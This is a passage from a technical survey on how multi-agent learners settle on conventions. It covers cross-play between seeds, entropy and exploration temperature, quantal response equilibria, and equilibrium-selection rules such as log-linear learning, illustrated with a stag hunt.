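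Among the remaining 11, policies from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17). Policies from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation therefore added no measurable loss beyond changing the seed.

Discarding half of the implementations limits the result to competent ones, but developers could run the same check on their own agents before pairing them with anyone else's. A more serious limit is that the test covered only one environment and one training method, Other-Play, which removes some arbitrary choices before training begins. In Overcooked, where the agents used plain self-play, changing a single coefficient made two groups of runs incompatible.

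### Reporting results that fall into groups

When runs fall into separate groups, their average may not describe any of them. Ten runs of Treutlein and colleagues' first lever game averaged −0.03 in cross-play, although the expected payoff is 0.5 for compatible pairs and −0.5 for incompatible ones. If 27% of runs in the running stag hunt example reach stag and the rest reach hare, the average payoff is 3.27. No run earns that payoff, and adding more seeds only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

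It is more useful to report how many runs reached each convention, with the returns within and between groups. This takes more runs than many studies use. If the chance that a run reaches stag is 27%, no run will reach it in 21% of five-seed studies and 4% of ten-seed studies. To have a 95% chance of seeing a convention that 2% of runs reach, researchers need 149 runs.

Cross-play matrices can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Eight seeds give 28 pairings, but the results are not independent, because each seed appears in seven pairings. In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, and 18 of the 28 pairings included at least one of them. The researchers therefore used each seed in only one pairing per implementation when they calculated confidence intervals. Weak seeds still affect the same share of pairings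 on average, but the pairings are independent, so the interval reflects the small number of seeds.

### Why separate driving agents stayed compatible

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained groups of ten agents to reach goals on a grid without colliding. Across 20 runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent earned much less reward when it was moved to a group that drove on the other side.

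Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found no such split between seeds. Their method, NOMAD, trains a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, then improves it through self-play on a map of another city, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. They tested all 25 pairings of five seeds at 48 training checkpoints, covering three transfers between cities. Average success rates in self-play and in cross-play between seeds never differed by more than about half a percentage point. At the most successful checkpoint for the Boston to Singapore transfer, both were 94.3%.

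Wang and colleagues credit the shared imitation policy and the penalty, which keep every run close to the same human style of driving. In terms of basins, all five seeds begin at nearly the same point, and the penalty discourages them from drifting apart. This explanation is plausible, but every agent in the cross-play test had this common start, so the test can't show how much the start contributed.

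The shared start also can't explain which side of the road the agents chose. Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left, so the imitation policy started out favoring the wrong side for the new city. The map provided the traffic direction, and the simulator placed cars and goals along the map's lanes. The agents on the grid had no such cue and had to create the convention themselves.

The driving scores may also be insensitive to other conventions. Each scenario lasts nine seconds, and collisions played a part in only 0.7% of episodes after training for Singapore. Most remaining failures occurred because cars ran out of time. Disagreements about who yields could be too rare to affect the average score much.

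Agents that are compatible across seeds also may not be compatible with people. Success rates fell when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost conventions, since an agent that expects others to make room may fail when they don't. But replayed cars can't react, so they are less responsive than real drivers would be.

### Choosing a convention with starting data

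NOMAD uses human data to give all its runs a common start. Lerer and Peysakhovich use data to steer training towards the convention of a particular group. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, the learner receives a small set of states and the actions that members of the group took in them. It then trains all the agents in simulation to maximise

expected return + λ × (sum of the log probabilities of the observed actions).

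The first term rewards good play, and the second rewards agreement with the observations. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

The running stag hunt shows how this changes the basins. Suppose the data consist of one observation of hunting for each agent, and both agents hunt with the same probability x. The extra term is λ ln x, so gradient ascent gives

x′ = 4x − 3 + λ/x.

With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero at 0.25 and 0.5. Agents that start above 0.5 reach stag, whereas without the data they would have to start above 0.75. Agents that start below 0.5 settle at 0.25, a resting point that the original game doesn't have. If λ exceeds 9/16, the right-hand side is always positive, so the agents reach stag from any start and stay there if λ then fades to zero.

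Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a constant λ can create new equilibria in this way and recommend reducing it over time to be sure of avoiding them. In their experiments, a constant λ of 1 appeared to cause no problems.

They also proved a theorem about a simpler process, in which two agents take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current policy. Before learning starts, the agents copy the observed actions into their random starting policies. The theorem covers games where this process always converges and where moving one agent closer to an equilibrium never moves the other's best reply further from it. In these games, copying the observations never removes a starting policy from the basin of the observed equilibrium, and at least one possible observation enlarges the basin.

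In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each agent, were enough for new agents to learn to drive on the right side of the road. Agents that imitated the same observations without self-play didn't become competent drivers. The observations only had to show which convention to follow, because agents could learn the rest through self-play.

The method also worked in a language game, where a speaker with 20 available symbols tells a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, so separately trained pairs rarely understand each other. Imitation alone could teach the speaker its simple mapping from landmarks to symbols, but the listener, which also has to navigate, needed self-play as well.

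In the stag hunt, two agents moved around an 8 × 8 grid. Reaching a plant gave an agent a reward of 1, and stepping on a stag together gave each agent 5. This was a harder test because independent training did not lead to joint hunting, the convention in the data, in any replicate. Early in training, agents rarely reach the stag at the same moment, so hunting yields little reward and they learn to gather plants instead.

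To obtain examples of hunting, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs. They trained other agents in a modified game where plants gave no reward and a lone hunter received 0.1, so hunting was worthwhile whatever the partner did. They then gave samples of hunting to new learners in the original game. With a moderate number of samples, the learners often converged to hunting, and earned almost as much with a hunting partner as two trained hunters did together. Imitation alone was again not enough. Observations could therefore lead new learners to an equilibrium that they wouldn't have found themselves.

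## Exploration temperature and entropy bonuses

When Lauffer and colleagues trained two groups of cooking agents with different entropy coefficients, the groups could not work together in one of the kitchens. The exploration temperature in Q-learning controls randomness in much the same way as an entropy coefficient. Randomness helps a learner discover what its actions are worth, but when two agents learn together, it also changes what those actions are worth, because each agent must respond to a partner that sometimes acts at random. In the running stag hunt example, enough randomness removes the stag equilibrium.

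### Smooth Q-learning and its rest points

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, studied a smooth version of Q-learning. Instead of jumping after each reward, the value Q of an action moves steadily towards its current average reward r, so that Q′ = a(r − Q), where a is the learning rate. Each agent hunts stag with probability

x = exp(Q_stag/T) / (exp(Q_stag/T) + exp(Q_hare/T)).

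The agent almost always takes the action with the higher value when the exploration temperature T is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when T is very large.

To get an equation for x, take the log-odds of hunting, ln(x/(1 − x)), which equal (Q_stag − Q_hare)/T. If the partner hunts with probability y, the two rewards differ by 4y − 3, so the log-odds change at the rate a[(4y − 3)/T − ln(x/(1 − x))]. Multiplying by x(1 − x) turns this into the rate of change of x. With a suitable unit of time, the result is

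x′ = x(1 − x)[4y − 3 − T ln(x/(1 − x))],

and the partner's equation is the same with x and y exchanged. At T = 0 this is the replicator equation. The new term pulls x towards one half, and pulls harder as x approaches 0 or 1. The derivation assumes that agents try both actions many times between changes of policy, so that the value of a rare action keeps up with that of a common one.

An entropy bonus leads to the same rest points. The entropy of the agent's choice, −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), is largest at one half, and its slope is −ln(x/(1 − x)). An agent that maximises its payoff plus T times this entropy therefore follows the gradient given by the bracket above. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove more generally that, for any number of agents and actions, smooth Q-learning is replicator dynamics in a game whose payoffs include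 the entropy.

Learning comes to rest inside the square when both brackets are zero, which means

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(4y − 3)/T)) and y = 1/(1 + exp(−(4x − 3)/T)).

Such a point is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every agent chooses better actions more often, but doesn't always choose the best one, given the others' equally noisy choices. As the temperature T goes to 0, QREs approach Nash equilibria. Only the ratio of payoffs to temperature matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

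### Heating and cooling the running stag hunt

At a QRE with equal temperatures, the two agents must hunt equally often. Each agent's formula rises with its partner's probability, so if x were smaller than y, the formulas would make y smaller than x. We therefore only need to solve

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 3)/T)), or equivalently T = (4p − 3)/ln(p/(1 − p)).

In the second form, the right-hand side is negative for p between 0.5 and 0.75, so there are no solutions in that range. Below 0.5 there is exactly one solution for every temperature. Above 0.75 the right-hand side rises from 0 to a maximum and falls back to 0, so this range has two solutions for temperatures below the maximum and none for temperatures above it. Kianercy and Galstyan's condition for the maximum becomes T = 4p(1 − p) here, and combining it with the equation gives p ≈ 0.925 and T ≈ 0.279.

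| Temperature | Hare-side solution | Unstable solution | Stag-side solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.782 | above 0.999 |
| 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0.829 | 0.992 |
| 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 0.30 | below 0.001 | none | none |
| 1.00 | 0.059 | none | none |
| 2.00 | 0.28 | none | none |

The unstable solution replaces the mixed equilibrium as the starting probability of hunting stag that identical agents must exceed to reach the stag equilibrium. This threshold rises with the temperature, from 0.75 without exploration to 0.867 at T = 0.25.

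Kianercy and Galstyan proved that learning always converges to one of these rest points. In log-odds coordinates, the area of any region of starting policies shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures. This rules out endless cycles in a two-dimensional system, so if there is only one rest point, learning converges to it from every starting policy.

Now suppose two agents start at a high temperature and cool slowly, which is called annealing. Each hunts stag 28% of the time at T = 2, about 6% at T = 1, and almost never at T = 0.3. When the stag-side solution appears at T = 0.279, the agents are far from it, so they stay on the hare branch down to T = 0.

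Two agents that hunt stag together at T = 0.1 still do so 97% of the time when the temperature is raised to 0.25, and 92% of the time at 0.279, where each earns about 3.65 per round. Slightly above that temperature, the stag-side solution vanishes and both agents move all the way to hare. Lowering the temperature back to 0.1 then doesn't restore stag hunting, because joint hare is also stable there. This dependence on past temperatures is called hysteresis. The agents return to hunting stag together only if the temperature falls while both still hunt stag often enough, for example more than 78.2% of the time when it returns to 0.1.

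### Why cooling selects the risk-dominant equilibrium

The hare branch can't cross to the stag side, because it would have to pass through p = 0.5. The log-odds are zero there, so a rest point would require stag and hare to have equal payoffs against a partner that plays each with probability one half. In the running example, hare's payoff against that partner is 1 higher, which makes hare risk-dominant. The same argument applies to every symmetric coordination game with two actions. At a very high temperature, the solution lies just on the risk-dominant side of one half, and the continuous path stays on that side as the temperature falls, regardless of which equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

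For two drivers choosing a side of the road, neither side is risk-dominant and p = 0.5 is a rest point at every temperature. It is stable above T = 0.5. Below that, the drivers drift to the left or the right depending on small chance events. Annealing therefore delays the choice of convention, but different runs can still settle on different sides.

Garrido-Merchán argues that annealing succeeds because the solution is unique and locally stable at every temperature along the path. This fits his worked example, which has one Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the solution is unique only above a temperature of 0.279, and below that the agents stay at hare because of their history.

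When the two players have different payoffs, theorists compare equilibria by the product of what each player would lose by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, Turocy (2005) traced the path numerically to compute equilibria and showed that in two-by-two games it ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium if the noisy response satisfies a monotonicity condition. But the endpoint depends on the form of the noise. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) showed that quantal response methods need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium in these games. In a logarithmic variant, the path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. For example, if one equilibrium gives the players 16 and 1, the other gives them 4.5 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing,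 the products are 16 and 20.25, so the second equilibrium is risk-dominant. The sums of square roots are 5 and 4.24, so the logarithmic variant selects the first.

There is some numerical support for larger games. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models using a three-player game, in which one player chooses one of 500 prompts and the other two each choose one of 17 models to answer it. The game has at least 80 pure equilibria, each with its own ranking. To select one, the researchers started at T = 1 and lowered the temperature by 5% at a time, solving for the new QRE at each step, until T reached 0.01 or the QRE was close enough to a Nash equilibrium.

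They then searched for 127 other approximate equilibria that gave clearly different rankings. To measure risk, they assumed that each player was unsure which of the 128 equilibria the others were following. Players initially treated all 128 as equally likely, then shifted their beliefs towards the equilibria that gave higher payoffs. Under the final beliefs, the annealed equilibrium had the highest total expected payoff. This agrees with the two-action theory, but the result comes from a single game, and the other equilibria came from a search designed to find different ones.

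Liu and colleagues also point out that duplicating actions changes where the path starts. Suppose the running game has four hunting actions, all with the same effect, and one for hare. At a very high temperature agents choose each action equally often, so they hunt 80% of the time. This is above the 75% threshold, so cooling now leads to stag. With two hunting actions they start at 67% and still end at hare. The payoffs are the same in each case, so a designer's choice of action set can decide the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a version that treats identical actions as one.

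### Agents with different temperatures

If the agents explore at different rates, a curve of critical temperature pairs replaces the single value of 0.279. At one end of the curve, the partner's temperature is near zero. In the running game, such a partner always hunts if the first agent hunts more than 75% of the time. The first agent's payoff is then 1 higher from hunting than from hare, so it hunts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), where T is its temperature. This probability exceeds 0.75 only if T is below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. Joint hunting can therefore survive when one agent's temperature is more than three times 0.279, provided its partner doesn't explore. Above 0.91, that agent's exploration alone is enough to end joint hunting.

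Temporarily raising one agent's temperature can also increase the total payoff. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example in which the players earn 10 and 2 for matching on the first action, 5 and 4 for matching on the second, and nothing for a mismatch. The second player's temperature stays at 2. With the first player's temperature at about 1, the pair starts near the second equilibrium, choosing the first action with probabilities 0.05 and 0.14. Raising the first player's temperature until only one QRE remains, then returning it to 1, brings that player's probability of choosing the first action to 0.997. The total payoff rises from about 7.4 to 8.7, but the second player's payoff falls from 3.3 to 1.5. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, since the product of the players' payoffs is 20 at both, so the difference in temperature determines which one is selected.

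Unequal temperatures can even create stable outcomes that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. In one example, the first agent always does better with action A, by 0.1 if its partner plays B and by 1.1 if its partner plays A. The partner prefers A only when the first agent plays it more than 80% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play A. But if the first agent explores at T = 0.3 and the partner hardly explores, they can remain in an outcome where the partner plays B. The first agent then gains so little from A that it plays A only 58% of the time, so the partner still does better with B. This outcome persists until the first agent's temperature falls below about 0.07. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that such outcomes disappear when both temperatures are low enough, and that they can't occur when the temperatures are equal.

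### What an exploration phase can gain or lose

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that smooth Q-learning converges to a connected set of QREs in weighted potential games, with any number of agents, each with its own fixed temperature. In these games, when one agent changes its action, its payoff changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in a single function shared by all agents, called the potential. The proof adds each agent's entropy, weighted by its temperature, to the potential and shows that this sum rises until learning stops.

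In the running game, the potential is 1 at joint stag, 3 at joint hare and 0 when the agents choose different actions. At low temperatures the adjusted potential has a peak near each pure equilibrium, and at high temperatures only the hare-side peak remains. The potential is highest at joint hare even though hare pays less, because it measures what an agent loses by switching while the other does not.

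Their Theorem 4.1 shows that a temporary burst of exploration can lower or raise the agents' payoffs by any factor M, however large. With M = 100, each agent in the first game gets 200 if both hunt stag, 199 for taking hare while the other hunts stag, 2 if both take hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Stag is the better choice when the other agent hunts it with probability above 2/3. Agents that start with a 0.9 probability of hunting stag and explore little settle on stag and get 200 each. If they explore heavily for a while and then stop, they settle on hare and get 2 each.

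Changing one payoff reverses the result. If a lone stag hunter gets 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1/3 and stag becomes risk-dominant. Agents that both start at 0.2 would then settle on hare and earn 2, but a phase of heavy exploration moves them to stag, where they earn 200.

Theorem 4.2 describes when the result is predictable in two-action coordination games, with the actions labeled so that the second equilibrium is risk-dominant. Let x* and y* be the two agents' probabilities of playing the first action at the mixed equilibrium. If both exceed one half, as in the running game, then at every QRE, for any pair of temperatures, the agents play the first action either with probabilities above x* and y*, respectively, or both with probability below one half. Enough exploration by either agent therefore moves the pair to the risk-dominant side, where it stays after cooling.

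If one of the two values is above one half and the other is not, QREs also exist in the region between and connect the two sides. This happens in a game where the agents want to match but prefer different matches. In simulations of such a game, one agent followed the same exploration schedule in two runs, but the pair reached different equilibria because the other agent's schedule had changed. The equilibrium the agents reach here depends on the timing and intensity of exploration as well as on payoffs.

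In games with more actions, heavy exploration makes the outcome depend less on the starting point but does not always improve it. Leonardos and Piliouras ran a ten-action potential game from 100 starting points, raising and then lowering both agents' exploration temperatures. Every run ended at the best outcome, which has a potential of 10. When one agent explored less, every run ended at a potential of about 9.56, even those that started near the best outcome.

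### Larger groups

How much exploration guarantees a single QRE when many agents learn together? Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied games in which agents interact only with their neighbours in a network and add up the payoffs. One of their sufficient conditions is

T_k > δ_k × (number of neighbours of agent k),

where δ_k is the most that one neighbour's switch can change the payoff of any of agent k's actions. They also have two conditions based on the payoff matrices and the network's shape, which are sometimes less demanding.

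In the running game δ is 4, since a partner's switch changes the payoff to hunting from 4 to 0. The condition therefore requires a temperature above 4, about fourteen times what is actually needed, and at T = 4 the agents hunt 42% of the time, which is close to random play. If agents in a ring play the stag hunt with their two neighbours, the bound is 8 regardless of the number of agents. If 100 agents all play each other, it is 396. Part of this increase only reflects scale, because payoffs also grow with the number of neighbours.

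Other work suggests that the need for more exploration in large groups is at least partly real, not just an artefact of the bound. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports simulations in which the critical temperature, after scaling for the size of the game, rises with the number of players. *DICE* (2026), which uses entropy to coordinate language-model agents, gives a general uniqueness condition that becomes stricter as agents are added, and a weaker condition for agents that have little effect on each other.

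A unique QRE can still be a poor one, so Hussain and colleagues measure its distance from a Nash equilibrium as the most any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. For two stag hunters at T = 0.25, this is about 0.025 per round. As with the standard test for equilibrium, a low value doesn't mean the outcome is good, since joint hare at the same temperature has a value even closer to zero.

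### High entropy makes separate runs compatible

In common-payoff games, a single rest point also prevents runs with different seeds from settling on different conventions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They consider common-payoff games with a finite number of steps, in which each agent may see only part of the situation. A symmetry of such a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game essentially unchanged, like swapping left and right for the two drivers.

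According to the theorem, every such game has a finite entropy threshold. Above it, the policy gradient with an entropy bonus converges to the same joint policy from every starting policy, and no symmetry changes that policy. Agents from separate runs therefore score as well together as with the partners they trained with.

The proof starts from the limit in which only entropy matters, where the only rest point is uniformly random choice. Adding a small amount of reward moves this point slightly without creating another nearby. The entropy term also pulls very lopsided policies back towards uniform choice, so no rest point can exist far away. A symmetry maps rest points to rest points, so it must leave the only one unchanged.

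The result applies to learners that store their policies as a table of logits and follow the exact gradient in continuous time. An earlier version also covered noisy updates of finite size, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state that case as a conjecture.

They illustrate the theorem with a game in which both agents receive the payoff shown:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
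|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents each get 2 if they match on action 1 or action 2, but agents from runs with opposite conventions get −2 together. Action 3 always earns 1. In training with five seeds per entropy coefficient, the threshold above which agents stopped settling on a convention lay between 1.0 and 1.2. This agrees with a direct calculation that the symmetric policy, which chooses actions 1 and 2 equally often, becomes unstable below about 1.10. At a coefficient of 1.2, that policy chooses action 3 only 44% of the time and earns about 0.69.

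Removing the randomness after training recovers the rest. Forkel and colleagues let each agent always take its most probable action, which is action 3 here and pays 1. This greedy play works because the most probable action at the rest point also has the highest value. But that value is for play against a partner still acting at the training temperature, so greedy play is a best reply to the noisy partner and not necessarily to a greedy one.

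The theorem concerns entropy bonuses, such as PPO's usual one, that reward an agent for acting randomly in the situations it meets but not for steering towards situations where it can be more random later. The maximum-entropy objective instead counts future entropy as part of the return. Forkel and colleagues modify the game above so that a payoff of 2 leads to a second round with ten meaningless actions per agent. Matching on action 1 or action 2 now gives access to extra entropy, so a higher coefficient strengthens the incentive to pick a convention, and two incompatible optima remain at any coefficient.

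### Hanabi and Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues tested the idea with deep networks on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score at most 25. They trained agents with independent PPO, then had them play greedily. The table gives average scores for their standard recurrent network over four seeds per setting, or five seeds for five-player games.

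| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher entropy coefficient lowers self-play scores only slightly and almost eliminates the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. With two players, the cross-play score beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from an algorithm designed for unfamiliar partners. With five players, a network that handles public and private information separately reduced the remaining gap to 0.14.

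Four seeds is a small sample, and the results at low entropy vary a lot. Another set of two-player runs at 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. The runs at 0.05 were much more consistent, averaging 24.45 and 24.48.

Other settings also affect the threshold. PPO estimates how good an action was from both observed rewards and a learned prediction of future reward. Relying more on the prediction lowered cross-play at a coefficient of 0.05 from 24.48 to 16.18, although self-play hardly changed. Errors in the prediction can favour one convention over another, which the exact gradient in the theorem never does. Networks that saw only the latest observation also needed a higher coefficient than networks with memory.

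In Overcooked, cross-play scores under greedy play sometimes kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.50. Earlier studies that the researchers knew of had used at most 0.1. The coefficient is easy to change, but a developer who measures only self-play would have little reason to raise it.

### When too much noise rules out good play

On the Yokai benchmark, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that agents could no longer learn to play well.

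A small signalling game shows how this can happen. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one −10. Alice can send one of two free signals, pay 3 to show Bob the animal, or quit for a payoff of 1. Bob can also decline to guess, for a payoff of 1. A private code using the free signals earns 10 in self-play but −10 with a partner who uses the opposite code. Showing the animal earns 7 with anyone. Agents trained with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 learned to show the animal when playing greedily.

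If showing the animal costs 8, Alice still nets 2 with a reliable partner, twice the payoff for quitting. But at a coefficient of 8.3, Bob guesses correctly only about 70% of the time even after seeing the animal, so his turn earns about 6.6 on average. After the cost of showing the animal, Alice gets 3.6 in the first version and −1.4 in the second, so she quits in the second. With lower coefficients, the agents return to private codes. No coefficient tested produced the best policy that works with every partner.

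High entropy can also favour an action that works only with a shared convention. In another of their examples, agents get a reward of 3 for matching on either of two equivalent actions, 2 for matching on a third, and nothing for a mismatch. The noisy agents prefer the first two actions equally, so when they act greedily they choose between them at random and get an average reward of 1.5, although always taking the third would give them 2. Other-Play can avoid this mistake because its random relabelling penalises the arbitrary choice directly.

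In the stag hunt with two hunting spots, high entropy leads every run to hare. An agent that treats the spots alike goes to each at most half the time, so its partner's expected payoff from hunting at either one is at most 2, compared with 3 for hare. If the four imaginary runs in the earlier cross-play matrix had all trained this way, their average cross-play payoff would have risen from 1.42 to 3, while their self-play payoff would have fallen from 3.75 to 3.

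## Learning rules whose fading noise selects an equilibrium

In the smooth equations for Q-learning, two agents that hunt stag together at a temperature of 0.25 do so forever. Agents that sample their actions in each round can make a few mistakes in a row and end up in the other equilibrium. If every mistake has some probability, the agents eventually leave any equilibrium, so the long-run outcome depends on which equilibrium is harder to leave and not on their starting policies.

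Suppose the agents leave one equilibrium with probability about ε per round and the other with probability about ε³. They spend about 1/ε² times as long in the second, a ratio that grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The exponent, here 1 or 3, is the resistance to leaving. When there are more than two resting points, a method the economist Peyton Young published in 1993 adds up the resistances of the lowest-resistance routes into each one from all the others. The resting point with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

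### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning goes back to work by Lawrence Blume, also from 1993. In each round, one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others repeat theirs. The revising agent calculates the payoff of each of its actions against the others' last actions, then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where T is the temperature.

At joint stag in the running game, the revising agent compares 4 with 3, so it switches to hare with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/T)). At joint hare it compares 3 with 0 and switches to stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(3/T)). After either mistake the two actions differ, and the next revision usually makes them match again. If the agent playing stag revises, it usually switches to hare, and if the agent playing hare revises, it usually switches to stag. With ε = exp(−1/T), the probability of leaving joint stag shrinks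 in proportion to ε as T falls, and the probability of leaving joint hare shrinks in proportion to ε³. The exponents 1 and 3 are the payoff losses that make hare risk-dominant, although agents with a different attitude to risk would weigh those losses differently.

| Temperature | Average rounds from stag to hare | Average rounds from hare to stag | Long-run share of time at joint hare |
|---|---|---|---|
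| 0.50 | 18 | 865 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 112 | 328,000 | 99.97% |
| 0.10 | 44,000 | 21 trillion | over 99.9999% |

With less noise, long-run play concentrates more on the selected equilibrium but takes longer to get there. At a temperature of 0.1, a pair that starts out hunting stag together keeps doing so for tens of thousands of rounds before the long-run prediction applies.

Under log-linear learning in any potential game, the long-run probability of a joint action is proportional to exp(potential/T), so the rule selects the joint action with the highest potential. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls this the efficient equilibrium. The name suits common-payoff games, where the potential is the shared reward and log-linear learning finds the best outcome. In the running stag hunt, however, the equilibrium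 with the highest potential is hare, even though both players get a higher payoff when they both choose stag.

### A rule that selects the highest total payoff

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a rule that selects the joint action with the largest sum of payoffs. Each agent needs to see only its own action and its own payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. A round works as follows:

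1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, but with probability ε^c it experiments with another one. The constant c is larger than the number of agents. A discontent agent picks any action with equal probability.
2. If a content agent repeats its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the agent adopts its latest action and payoff u as its benchmark. It becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u) and discontent if not.

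Higher payoffs therefore make agents settle sooner. If we divide the running game's payoffs by 5 and set ε to 0.01, an agent becomes content with joint stag 40% of the time, with hare 16% of the time and with hunting alone 1% of the time.

Marden and colleagues' theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that at every joint action, any group of agents can change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions. A single experiment can then make everybody discontent, so the probability of leaving any settled outcome is on the order of ε^c, where ε is the noise level. The probability of settling into an outcome is on the order of ε raised to the number of agents minus the sum of their payoffs. This exponent is lowest, and settling is therefore most likely under small noise, where the total payoff is highest.

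The selected outcome need not be an equilibrium. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1/2 each, two defectors get 1/3 each, and a lone defector gets 2/3 while its partner gets 0. The resistance to settling is 1 for mutual cooperation and 4/3 for every other outcome, so the rule selects cooperation, although either agent would gain by defecting. An earlier rule by Pradelski and Young selects only among equilibria. Rules of that kind use two more moods, hopeful and watchful, which help to identify equilibria, according to *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025).

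The running game isn't interdependent, because an agent that takes hare gets 3 whatever its partner does. This can keep agents at joint hare, even though the resistance to settling is 0.4 for joint stag and 0.8 for joint hare, which seems to favour stag. If both agents are content with hare and one tries stag, it gets 0 and becomes discontent, while its partner still gets 3 and stays content. The discontent agent then tries both actions while its partner keeps taking hare, and it usually settles on hare again.

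To break up joint hare, the discontent agent must first become content with hunting alone, which has a resistance of 1, compared with 0.4 for returning to hare. Only then can an experiment by its partner make both agents discontent. The effective resistance to leaving hare is therefore c + 0.6, compared with c for leaving stag. Once both agents are discontent, moving towards either equilibrium has the same resistance, 0.4, so the rule selects hare.

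A small change to the payoffs reverses this result. If the payoff for hare is 2.9 instead of 3 when both agents take it, the payoff to an agent taking hare depends on what its partner does, and the theorem applies. Leaving either equilibrium now has resistance c, while settling has resistance 0.4 for stag and 0.84 for hare, so the rule selects stag. Communication can also help. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a method by Menon and Baras in which agents tell each other whether they are content. The method replaces the interdependence condition with one on who affects or can message whom. In the running game, a discontent hunter could then unsettle a partner that is content with hare.

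### Games with several stages

Zhang and colleagues extended these rules to games with a fixed number of stages, where an action affects both the current reward and the situation the agents face next. Their program has a critic, which keeps a table of each joint action's value to each agent in each situation. This value is the immediate reward plus the average value so far of the play that follows. In each situation, the program's actor treats these values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies the chosen selection rule.

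Selection starts at the last stage, where no play follows and the table therefore contains only rewards. The rule works there exactly as in a one-shot game. Because the agents spend most of their time at the selected outcome, the average value of reaching the last stage converges. This fixes the values one stage earlier, and the argument repeats back to the first stage. The difficult part of the proof is that the earlier values keep changing while the agents learn. Zhang and colleagues show that if these values converge, the rule behaves in the long run as if it had used the final values from the start.

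Suppose either agent can call off the stag hunt before it begins, in which case both get 3.5. If the learning rule selects hare, the critic's estimated value of playing is 3, so the agents learn to call off the hunt. If the rule selects stag, the estimate is 4, so they learn to play.

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on a two-stage stag hunt. Two agents share a stag worth 7.5 only if both hunt it in both stages. One agent can catch a hare in a single stage, but hares are worth 2 in total, which the agents split if both take hare. The researchers changed only the actor's rule and ran each version 100 times for 10,000 updates. The agents increasingly chose joint hare with log-linear learning and joint stag with the Marden rule.

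Their version of the Marden rule makes a content agent reconsider when anyone's action changes, even if its own payoff doesn't. That would make the rule select stag in the original running game too, because an agent taking hare would react to a partner that starts hunting stag. But the agents must observe each other's actions, and the critic needs an entry for every joint action. For ten agents with five actions each, that is almost 9.8 million entries per agent in every situation.

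### Testing beliefs about the partner

Agents in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) instead hold explicit beliefs about each other. In the running game, each agent believes that its partner hunts with some probability and plays a slightly noisy best reply to that belief. Both keep their policies fixed for an epoch of many rounds, after which each may compare how often its partner hunted with the probability it believed. If the difference is too large to be sampling error, the agent draws a new belief at random.

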